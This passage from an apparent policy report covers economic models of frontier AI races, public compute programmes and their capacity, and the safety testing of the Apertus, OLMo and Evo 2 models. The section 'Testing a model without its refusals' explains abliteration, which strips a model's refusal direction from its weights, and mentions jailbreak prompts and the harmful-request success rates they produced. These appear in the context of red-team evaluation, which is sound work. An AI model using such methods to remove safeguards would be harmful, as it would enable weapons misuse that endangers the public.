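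The critical market size also matters for public spending on compute. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it lowers the risk of doom when the number of firms is below the cutoff and raises it when the number is above. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources are more likely to improve safety where there are few firms, because a firm with spare resources can spend them on safety as well as capability. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A government that helped many new laboratories reach the frontier would do the opposite. This concern does not apply to grants of computing time for universities, because they add no competitor.

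Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list cautious public entry among the policies that can improve welfare "in some environments". According to the university's account, a government project designed to put safety before speed would offer a safer route to AGI and would encourage private competitors to be more cautious. The account also says that if one company convincingly commits to slower and safer development, the others should respond by slowing down.

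This result applies only if the project is cautious and rivals believe it is. A national laboratory with orders to "sprint", as Sitaraman and Pascal put it, would be one more racer. The effect also depends on where the project gets its chips and staff. Taking them from companies that would have used them for speed slows the race somewhat, but if public money increases the total supply instead, the companies can go as fast as before.

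### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to quantify the effect of adding another laboratory. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory runs its own computers and chooses what share to use for making its AI more capable. The catastrophe is mainly loss of control, and if it happens, every laboratory loses everything.

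Delay has a cost and a benefit in this model. Each extra month is another month of living with a dangerous system, but safety research continues in the meantime. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64 per cent. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, V. It is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period. A laboratory accepts the month only if

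V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The symbols on the right are these:

- N is the number of laboratories.
- r is the discount rate, the loss in value when a payoff comes a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25 per cent.
- κ (kappa) measures how much the market rewards arriving early. Gan's figure is 0.075 a month, so a lead of one month multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a lead of one year multiplies them by about 2.5.
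- π (pi, here not the circle constant) is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize. Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times the business that each laboratory keeps whoever wins. This makes π 0.60 for two laboratories, 0.50 for three and 0.43 for four.

The formula comes from comparing what a laboratory loses and gains if it alone slows by a month. It loses r because the payoff comes later, and κ(N − 1)π/N because its chance at the prize falls. In return, it reduces only the danger from its own models, which is one Nth of the industry's total. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle. For three laboratories, the first term is 0.75 per cent and the second is 7.5 per cent, so the hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month. If a common rule slows all the laboratories together, the whole industry's danger falls and no laboratory's chance at the prize does,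 so the hurdle is only r.

| Laboratories | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Adding a fifth laboratory to Gan's model makes no further difference, because four laboratories already put all their compute into capability research except the 5 per cent that Gan reserves for safety.

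These figures come from an assumed scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three laboratories would spend half their compute on capability research. When Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25 per cent, the probability under the common rule is 3.8 per cent, so racing adds 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is 5 to 10 per cent. If the probability at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes laboratories choose the assumed speed, because their impatience alone would make them go faster.

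The rise from 53 to 81 per cent comes entirely from laboratories moving faster. Gan holds the industry's total danger fixed at any given speed, so each of four laboratories carries a quarter of it. This leaves out the possibility that each additional frontier model adds danger. When Gan instead gives each laboratory its own fixed amount of danger, individual laboratories may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises with each laboratory added, from one up to five.

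The case for delay also depends on safety research making progress over time. If it made none, a month of delay would have negative value, and laboratories would not slow down whether they were racing or bound by a common rule. The table should therefore carry little weight for people who doubt that anyone can learn to control a highly capable AI before building it.

A government could also try to lower κ. Halving it reduces the probability for three laboratories from 75 to 49 per cent, slightly more than removing one laboratory would. Rules that made it easy for customers to switch to a later product might lower κ by making an early lead less valuable. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager examined two other instruments, the price of compute and subsidies for safety, in a 2023 working paper that Gan cites. Gan's model leaves both out, since it assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate and that every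 laboratory spends the same share on safety.

### What happens if everyone shares their findings

Gan reaches a very different conclusion about laboratories that publish every capability finding immediately. They share one frontier and reach each milestone together, so extra research doesn't help any of them win the prize. Each laboratory's findings also speed up everyone's models, so a laboratory that slows down reduces the danger from all the models, not just its own. Both reasons to hurry disappear, and the laboratories slow to the pace that a common rule would set, even though each still cares only about its own profit.

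Economists usually count it as a drawback of open research that firms invest less when rivals can copy their results. Here the same weakness is what makes the world safer. It would also give public and nonprofit builders a strong argument, since many of them exist to publish. But Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short of the ideal:

1. They come late. A company that publishes a model six months after building it has had a six-month lead, so part of the contest returns.
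2. Laboratories keep some of their research private, and they can still get ahead with that part.
3. Published findings reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

The result also holds only if every laboratory shares its findings. If a public builder published its findings while the companies kept theirs secret, the companies would all move faster and still be racing one another. The model covers only the risk that AI escapes its developers' control, so it leaves out misuse, such as an attack by a terrorist who reads the findings or downloads the weights.

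### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a later decision, when to release a finished system that may be unsafe. Two firms can each release in the first period, or test in the first and release in the second. Testing gives only imperfect signals of whether the system is safe, while an early release reveals whether it is. Early release also wins a larger market share, for instance because user data improves the product. An unsafe system may cause a catastrophe, and the firm responsible pays for only part of the damage.

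Competition can lead both firms to release in the first period even when waiting would earn them more in total. This is more likely when their technologies are similar, because similar systems are more often safe together. Being first is most valuable when both systems are safe, since otherwise the rival has no product to sell. But when tests reveal little, similarity can have the opposite effect. Each firm may then wait, hoping the other will release first and show whether the technology works. Choi and colleagues find that as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, firms go from releasing too early to waiting for each other. When the danger is great enough, neither firm releases early, whether they compete or cooperate.

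The model compares one firm with two, so it does not show the effect of adding a sixth builder to five. It suggests that how a newcomer builds its system matters. A public laboratory that adapts an existing company's system would probably inherit that system's flaws and make the industry more uniform, while one that develops different methods would make the industry less uniform. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw a system that proves unsafe. A builder that publishes weights cannot do that, so it should have a stronger reason to wait than the model implies.

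### Builders that can win and builders that cannot

In most of these models, a new developer changes the others' behaviour only if it has a real chance of winning. In the version by Armstrong and colleagues where everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends only on enmity and the gap to the second-placed team. If enmity is 1 and the second team is 0.4 behind, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If a newcomer enters only 0.1 behind the leader, the safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent. A newcomer 0.6 behind the leader has no effect.

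Gan's formulas give a similar answer, although they allow for luck. A fourth laboratory that is level with the other three has a 25 per cent chance of winning the prize and makes them all race harder. A laboratory that will arrive a year later has a chance of about 12 per cent, and one that will arrive three years later has a chance of about 2 per cent. If the laboratory arriving three years later does not change the danger that each of the others poses, the others gain almost exactly as much from hurrying as they did before.

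Without public money, most builders with no chance of winning would stay out of the race. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) models a contest in which every team must pay for its research whether it wins or not, and finds that only the most competitive teams take part. Public money can change this by letting a laboratory enter a race it could not justify commercially. Whether that raises the risk depends on the amount. With its announced funding, the European Future AI Initiative will probably be unable to win, so American companies will have little reason to react to it.

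A builder that cannot win the race may still be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to a technology that states must test repeatedly, so that the loser's carelessness can also cause the disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of the danger grows, because each state bears the burden of its own caution while everyone shares the benefit. Dangerous biological research fits this case because a pathogen can escape from the second-best laboratory as easily as from the best. AI may come to fit it too, if models behind the frontier are capable enough to escape control or help someone make a weapon.

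Builders that are far behind may show restraint. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, finds that a laggard will not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader, provided that the two are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. The danger grows with greater hostility. According to a summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues, related work by the same group finds that a large gap between rivals raises risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. A European laboratory that trails American ones is therefore probably less dangerous than a weak state that regards the leader's success as a disaster.

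In these models, the most worrying builder is one close enough to the leaders to frighten them but not far enough ahead to set the pace. Its caution alone also does little to reduce the risk. Gan calculates that if one of three racing laboratories cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This is only 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would bring. Adding a slow fourth laboratory would do much less, because it would leave all three racers in place.

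This looks less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that cautious public entry can help, perhaps partly because the two models rest on different assumptions about how rivals respond. In Gan's model, when one of several equal laboratories slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is large compared with the business each keeps whether or not it wins. With two laboratories, any prize is enough. With three, the prize must be more than three times that business, and with four, more than eight times. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up. Gan assumes a prize of exactly three times, so a slight slowdown by one of three laboratories has no effect on the others. A cautious public laboratory is therefore more likely to get its rivals to slow down when it has one large rival than when it has five.

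### The White House Accord and agreements on pacing

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said publicly that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September he called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, recount that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits.

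On 29 September the President and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company is to have four layers of control: internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, contains no penalties, and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

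In Gan's model such an accord does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster. It can reduce risk if the audits lead companies to do more for safety, but companies then also do more capability research, which offsets part of the reduction. If every laboratory raised safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its compute, the three racers would raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent, whereas the same effort under a common rule would reduce it to 4 per cent. Gan does not model the audits themselves, which might catch a dangerous system before anyone uses it.

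Another builder would make little difference to the accord. If a public laboratory signed it and adopted the four layers, the companies' incentive to hurry would not change. If the laboratory stayed out, the accord would lose one set of audits but otherwise work as before. Newcomers would affect an agreement on pace much more, because each member holds back only as long as it believes the others are complying.

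The simplest case is two firms that watch each other closely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and both firms are in danger whenever the more capable one gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low compared with the profits, both race. If it is high, they hold back without a treaty or government forcing them to, since each knows the other also wants to avoid disaster. In between, either outcome can be stable, depending on what the firms expect of each other.

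Other economists doubt that danger has this effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "cancellation effect", in which a catastrophe harms every competitor alike and so cancels out when each decides how soon to deploy. It concludes that even an enormous risk deters nobody. The disagreement is largely about whether one developer's restraint makes the world safer. Holding back is pointless if a rival will cause the disaster anyway, but it helps if the danger comes from the leader and the leader can stop. Each additional builder near the frontier moves the world towards the first case, because more rivals are ready to overtake a leader that stops.

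Secrecy also makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms can temporarily hide their best models, each can build a larger lead before the other responds, which makes breaking the agreement more attractive. This qualifies the older worry that information makes races more dangerous. Knowing a rival's strength may tempt a firm to cut corners in a single contest, but firms that compete repeatedly need that knowledge to trust each other.

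Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models trust between two firms, each of which suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. Both race until disaster strikes if trust is low, but two rational firms almost always stop if it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, either can happen, and faster detection can at first make things worse because each firm then prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. If all firms can immediately see when a rival stops, and all know that the others are rational, the argument for stopping extends to any number of firms.

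Those conditions are demanding, and they become harder to meet as the number of builders grows. If a company is 90 per cent sure of each rival, and its doubts about them are independent, it is 81 per cent sure of two rivals together and only 59 per cent sure of five. The temptation to cheat also grows. With Gan's assumed prize, and before counting the added danger, a laboratory certain to win by breaking a common rule would multiply its expected payoff by 1.6 in a race of two laboratories, by 2 in a race of three and by 2.3 in a race of four.

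A public builder could reduce these problems if it was open to inspection, or if it replaced several national projects with one. But it might also object to a rule that gives every laboratory the same limit, because a newcomer that obeyed the rule would stay behind. Critics complain that such rules protect incumbents, and a government that had just spent billions on a laboratory to catch up would feel this strongly. An exemption for latecomers would be fairer to them and would be safe while they were well behind, but the leaders would want it to end before the latecomers caught up.

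A state's decision to build frontier AI may itself start a race with other states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual argument for racing, which treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that advocates of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, a government should count the foreign response as a drawback of building a frontier laboratory, and it has reason to make clear from the start whether the laboratory is meant to win the race.

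## What national compute programmes provide

In the formal models, public computing power affects a race only if it brings a builder close to the leaders, and no national programme yet provides enough to do that. The largest machines now running under these programmes have about 4,000 to 24,000 AI chips each. The largest private data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The United States and the EU have announced machines that would narrow the gap, but nobody can train a model on them yet.

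Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) defines one H100-equivalent as 1,979 trillion operations per second (teraFLOPS) on 8-bit numbers. The private figures in the table are Epoch AI's estimates, while the public figures are calculated from the number of chips and their rated speed.

| Machine or programme | Main users | AI chips | H100-equivalents |
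|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, United States | Researchers, teachers, students | Lent by agencies and companies | about 3,800 |
| Isambard-AI, UK | Researchers, small firms, start-ups | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | 5,400 |
| Lux, United States | Genesis Mission projects, paying partners | over 4,000 AMD MI355X | 10,000 |
| Alps, Switzerland | Researchers | 10,752 Nvidia GH200 | 10,800 |
| JUPITER, EU and Germany | Researchers, firms | about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 24,000 |
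| IndiaAI Mission | Start-ups, researchers, agencies | about 38,000 of several kinds, at many sites | tens of thousands |
| CalCompute, California | None yet | None | 0 |
| Solstice, United States (announced) | Energy Department and partners | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | about 250,000 |
| A large EU gigafactory (out to tender) | Firms, researchers, public bodies | roughly 100,000 | about 250,000 |
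| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | Nvidia | 1,019,000 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX's AI division | Nvidia | 1,475,000 |

Colossus 2 has about 270 times the capacity of Isambard-AI. Comparing single sites understates the gap, because the leading companies use several. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI already had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

The private sites are also growing faster. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists an addition of 255,000 H100-equivalents to the Abilene site for 1 November 2026, at an estimated cost of $7.8 billion. That addition alone was as large as Solstice, the biggest machine the American government has announced for science.

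### American science programmes

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) reaches many people but owns little hardware. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024 and is now making it permanent (Government Executive, 2026). In its first two and a half years, it connected about 900 research teams and educators with computing power, data and models (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). NSF is paying the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre. The money covers coordination, not buying machines (GrantExec, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*).

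The machines come from federal agencies, universities and, by NSF's count, more than 25 private-sector partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* describes a monthly round of allocations and puts the pooled capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a million teraFLOPS). If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, which chips process at about half the 8-bit speed, it equals the capacity of about 3,800 H100s, or four for each team.

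The Energy Department's Genesis Mission has far more money. President Trump created it in November 2025 to double American scientific productivity within a decade. After a year it had 297 projects at 369 institutions and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from its partners, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). The White House has also announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). There is a dispute over how much of this money is new. In an interview, the programme's head, Darío Gil, rejected reports that the department is diverting other research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

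Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is the mission's first new supercomputer. OLCF, the Oak Ridge centre that operates it, reserves half of Lux's time for Genesis projects. The other half is for paying users, including the chip maker AMD, which shared the cost of the machine. AMD will use some of that time for development and testing and offer some to new partners. The smallest purchase buys enough time to run 3,200 chips for 18 days.

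Two larger machines, Solstice and Equinox, are to follow at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. American Nuclear Society's *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers* reports plans for 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Solstice and 10,000 in Equinox, which is due in 2026. *Genesis Mission*, from Argonne's computing centre (ALCF), still described both as in early development.

Official totals can make the public machines look much bigger than they are. *Genesis Mission*, a presentation by Myshatyn (2026), lists the department's supercomputers at over 4 zettaFLOPS (4,000 exaFLOPS) on about 230 megawatts of power. That would be 2 million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2 has. But Colossus 2 draws 1,246 megawatts, and at its efficiency 230 megawatts would support only about 270,000 H100-equivalents. The total uses an unspecified low precision, which can inflate the figure, and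 almost certainly includes machines that are not yet running. Lux supplies only 1 per cent of the total, even at 4-bit precision.

### Britain's grants of computer time

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) publishes the clearest rules on how much computing time each user can get. It consists mainly of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge. The government will have invested about £350 million in the two by 2030, according to its *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Projects must take place in the UK, and applicants request time in GPU hours (one chip for one hour). A first-time user can get up to 10,000, equivalent to about 14 chips for a month. That would be enough for a safety researcher to study the inner workings of a downloaded model, but not to train a large one.

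The UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered much larger grants. A project could request up to 1.4 million of the 8 million GPU hours available. That maximum is equal to using all of Isambard-AI for about 11 days. Each applicant reviews up to five other proposals, and a partly random draw helps to choose among the strong ones. The grants include no money, so a university still has to fund the salaries of anyone who uses them.

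Start-ups can apply for compute separately through Sovereign AI, a government programme that also invests in companies. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes grants of up to 1 million GPU hours for a small number of "strategically significant" firms. In three months, more than 200 applicants asked for a total of 67 million hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI has about 48 million hours a year, and it also has to serve scientists.

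The government has promised to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030. Twenty times the original capacity would be roughly 110,000 to 130,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the private site Colossus 1 had in September 2024. In April 2026 the minister responsible told Parliament that neither main machine had gained a chip since the launch in July 2025 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). UKRI, the national research funder, has since begun to offer time on Zenith, another machine in Cambridge.

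A new £750 million machine is part of that expansion. The British science ministry's *Expression of Interest* (DSIT, 2026) plans a first phase for early 2028 and a second by the financial year 2029/30. The machine will then need 20 to 30 megawatts, about a fortieth of what Colossus 2 draws today. Over half of the budget is for chips that specialise in running trained models, which makes the machine less suitable for large training runs.

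### European, Indian and Californian plans

The EU has put €2.6 billion into 19 AI factories in 16 countries, according to EuroHPC JU, the body that buys supercomputers for the EU and its member states. The most powerful is probably JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany. Models trained on the EU's machines include Spain's ALIA-40B, which has 40 billion parameters.

The planned gigafactories would be much larger. The EU and its members would contribute up to €10 billion and expect at least €20 billion from private investors, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026). eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that up to three large sites could each receive €1 billion from the EU, and up to four smaller ones €500 million each. By its second phase, a large site needs at least four times as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful AI factory, according to ITPro's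 *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. If the comparison is with JUPITER, the minimum is about 100,000 chips.

None of these sites has a contract yet. Bids for one group were due on 3 December 2026, and EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for the other to February 2027 so that governments could finish their budgets (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Companies will lead the consortia that own and run the sites. The public bodies will buy computing time from the consortia (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026), and how much they buy will determine how much a public builder can use.

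Switzerland's programme is small by these standards, but it has used a large share of Alps, the national supercomputer in Lugano, for one model, Apertus. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026), the centre that runs Alps, that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models".

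The IndiaAI Mission rents chips instead of building a national machine. In 2024 the Indian government approved about ₹10,370 crore ($1.25 billion) for five years of computing, datasets, training and other work under the mission. By late 2025 private cloud companies were offering about 38,000 chips through it, at subsidised prices averaging less than a dollar an hour per chip. Its best-known grant gave the start-up Sarvam AI 4,096 H100 chips for six months to build an Indian language model, and Sarvam has since released one with 105 billion parameters. The grant amounts to about 18 million GPU hours, 13 times the largest grant in the British call.

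California's public computing cluster, CalCompute, is still being planned and has no chips, users or rules for allotting time. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, set up a consortium to design it, with a proposal due by 1 January 2027. The work depends on the legislature funding it.

### How long a frontier training run would take

The largest training run whose size is publicly known is still that of Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. To find how long Isambard-AI would need for the same run, divide the operations by the machine's useful speed:

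time = C ÷ (n × p × u)

C is the 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and n is the number of chips, 5,448. Each chip's top speed, p, is 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and u is the share of that speed that training achieves in practice, about 40 per cent. Training would take 230 million seconds, or a little over seven years, if the machine did nothing else and never broke down. Training at 8-bit precision could halve the time.

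Frontier models have probably grown since Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train the largest language models has risen about fivefold a year. At that rate, a training run at the end of 2026, 17 months after Grok 4, would use about ten times as much compute as Grok 4 did. The table applies the same assumptions to training runs of both sizes.

| Machine | Run the size of Grok 4's | Run ten times larger |
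|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 7 years | 73 years |
| Lux | 4 years | 40 years |
| Alps | 4 years | 37 years |
| JUPITER | 20 months | 17 years |
| Solstice, as announced | 2 months | 19 months |
| Colossus 2 | 10 days | 3 months |

The real gap is wider, because companies also run many experiments before a final training run, and hundreds of users share a public machine. The largest British grant, 1.4 million GPU hours, provides about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 0.4 per cent of the amount used to train Grok 4. If Sovereign AI had given one company all 67 million GPU hours that start-ups requested, that company could have completed about a fifth of Grok 4's training.

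Solstice, by contrast, could repeat Grok 4's training in two months if it matches its announced size and one project uses the whole machine. Private sites passed that size in the first half of 2025, so Solstice would still be some way behind them, but it could train a general model good enough for the leading companies to notice.

However, a model does not have to be at the frontier to be dangerous. Evo 2, which the American nonprofit Arc Institute trained on DNA from across the living world, took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, as many as one of the largest British grants provides. Most users of public machines will never train anything hazardous, but a few grants are large enough to train a specialised biological model that would concern biosecurity experts. How programmes vet such work therefore matters more for misuse than how their machines compare with Colossus 2.

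### Checks before and after access

The published checks mostly cover the applicant and data security. In Britain, assessors score proposals partly on "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations", alongside scientific ambition and the need for more computing. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* also sets expectations for due diligence on British and foreign collaborators. Sovereign AI does due diligence on the start-ups it supports and expects them to obey the law, including copyright law.

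None of these published criteria requires a dangerous-capability evaluation of the resulting model, even though the open call's priorities include engineering biology and Sovereign AI's include "dual-use systems". An assessor could still reject a worrying proposal under the ethics criterion. But the open call's assessors are other applicants, who may be experts in fusion or medical imaging and know little about how someone could misuse a biological model.

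American checks focus on preventing information from leaking. Lux uses the Energy Department's "Moderate" security controls, which allow users to bring export-restricted data and software. The wider Genesis platform will have open, restricted and classified environments, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*. According to ALCF, the mission is also developing shared tools for evaluating scientific models and making them safer. Such security controls make theft harder, which matters because intruders have broken into academic supercomputers before, but they don't stop builders from publishing their own models.

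Governments could easily ask for more, because users of a public machine have to describe their projects first, whereas a developer with its own chips can start a training run without telling anyone. A programme could require a safety plan for any biological model above a certain size, and a test before the model's release. The British government already reserves the right to pause projects so that urgent national work can use the machines, and it could add to its terms a right to pause them for safety reasons.

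### Whether the programmes add a frontier builder

No programme has yet added a competitor at the frontier. NAIRR, Alps, the Genesis projects now under way and most of AIRR mainly support science, along with some safety research. NAIRR's goals include making AI easier to interpret and more secure, and Sovereign AI prioritises work on "trust & assurance". But computing time does not provide access to the weights of the strongest closed models, so researchers who rely on these machines mostly study weaker ones.

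Other parts of the programmes subsidise private developers. *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Sovereign AI gave the London start-up Cosine 500,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI to train a coding model, and that Sovereign AI's investment arm obtained an option to join Cosine's next funding round. India's grant to Sarvam also subsidises a private developer, and the gigafactories will be private businesses with public customers. These subsidies increase the number of companies that can build useful models, but none of those companies is close enough to the leaders to affect the race.

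Large companies also gain from programmes meant to reduce dependence on them. Burt reports that Microsoft has promised Genesis $60 million, of which $40 million is credit for Microsoft's own cloud and AI services. A university that builds its work on those services may find it hard to switch providers. If a government relies on donated computing, it still lacks the independent fallback that Sitaraman and Pascal wanted from public AI.

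This record is not enough to tell whether public computing has raised or lowered catastrophic risk. The programmes count teams, projects and hours, but rarely publish what people trained or whether any of it made AI safer. Most are also too small or too new to have had a measurable effect. Meanwhile, private investment has added far more builders than these programmes have. The first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

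Solstice and the gigafactories could change this, depending on how their owners divide the computing time. The Energy Department intends to run existing frontier models for its scientists and to train scientific models with up to a trillion parameters. Training a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, would take about a quarter of the compute used to train Grok 4, or about two weeks on all of Solstice. Solstice could also train a general-purpose model if the government decided to.

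The European Future AI Initiative is the obvious candidate in Europe for a large share of a gigafactory's compute. It could train a model bigger than Grok 4 if it had the whole of a large gigafactory for several months, but with only a few per cent of one it would be in the same position as today's public builders.

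## How public and nonprofit builders test and safeguard their models

Publicly funded computers are small, so the models that universities and nonprofits train on them are mostly too weak to help cause a catastrophe. This makes it hard to tell how careful the builders are, since a release may turn out harmless because the builder tested the model well or because the model could not have done much damage. Their caution will matter if cheaper training brings them closer to the frontier, because in the formal models of AI risk, a newcomer reduces risk only if it is cautious.

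Three builders have published enough to compare. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, built OLMo. The Arc Institute, a biomedical nonprofit in California, built Evo 2 with Nvidia and several universities.

| | Apertus 1.5 | OLMo 3 | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Open, multilingual alternative to commercial models | Open research on language models | Reading and designing DNA |
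| Main funding | Swiss government, including computing time | Philanthropy, the NSF and Nvidia | Philanthropy, with help from Nvidia |
| Largest version | 70 billion parameters | 32 billion | 40 billion |
| Published | Weights, data, code | Weights, data, code | Weights, data, code |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Manual tests, some by outside specialists, on copies without refusals | Mainly benchmarks of refusal | Checks that it handles the excluded viruses badly |
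| Main safeguard | Refusal training | Refusal training | Training data without viruses that infect people, animals or plants |
| Who could stop a release | The project, advised by its safety lead | The institute | The institute |

All three exist partly to publish. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) aim to narrow the gap between fully open models and models released only as weights. They also publish the values they train the model to follow. The technical report on the first version, *Apertus* (2025), sets these out in a charter that draws on Switzerland's constitution and democratic traditions.

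The Swiss Confederation funds Apertus, according to *Apertus* (2025), an account by USI, a university in Lugano. Version 1.5 was allocated 9 million GPU hours, more than Britain's open call offered all its applicants combined. In 2025 the NSF and Nvidia promised Ai2 about $150 million over five years to build open models for science. Nvidia supports two of these three builders, and it sells more chips when more organisations train models.

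None of the language models is near the frontier. With its reasoning mode off, the larger Apertus 1.5 solved 3 of the 30 problems in the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics contest. The leading companies' models solved nearly all of them that year. OLMo is about as capable as Apertus. Evo 2 is among the strongest models in genomics, though it can't hold a conversation. Researchers have used the Evo models to design working viruses that infect bacteria.

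### Testing a model without its refusals

Abliteration is a quicker way than fine-tuning to stop a downloaded model from refusing. A model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in the numbers that represent its internal state, and removing that direction from the weights makes the model rarely refuse. The Swiss team abliterated every candidate for release and tested the altered copies alongside the originals. These tests only partly meet Tse and colleagues' advice that developers should judge an open model by its most dangerous version, because the team did not also train the copies on harmful material.

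The testers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. For weapons, they imagined a moderately skilled attacker asking the model how to make one at home. The altered copies wrote realistic-looking recipes, but none of those examined was complete enough to follow or added to what is already on the web.

The scenario left out biological weapons because they require specialised equipment. Xu and colleagues say that testing for biological weapons matters for frontier models but is not a primary concern for a medium-sized one. That is a reasonable judgement about Apertus, but the in-house test therefore did not cover the kind of misuse most likely to kill on a mass scale. The Spiez Laboratory, the government's centre for nuclear, biological and chemical threats, had early access to test for all three. Xu and colleagues do not report its findings separately.

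The team also ran standard benchmarks on its own models and several others. The first column of results shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded. Some of the requests used human-written "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around refusals. The second column shows the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded | Hazardous-knowledge questions answered correctly |
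|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion parameters | 26.5% | 53.5% |
| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion | 29.1% | 56.7% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 21.0% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion (Alibaba) | 1.6% | 45.8% |
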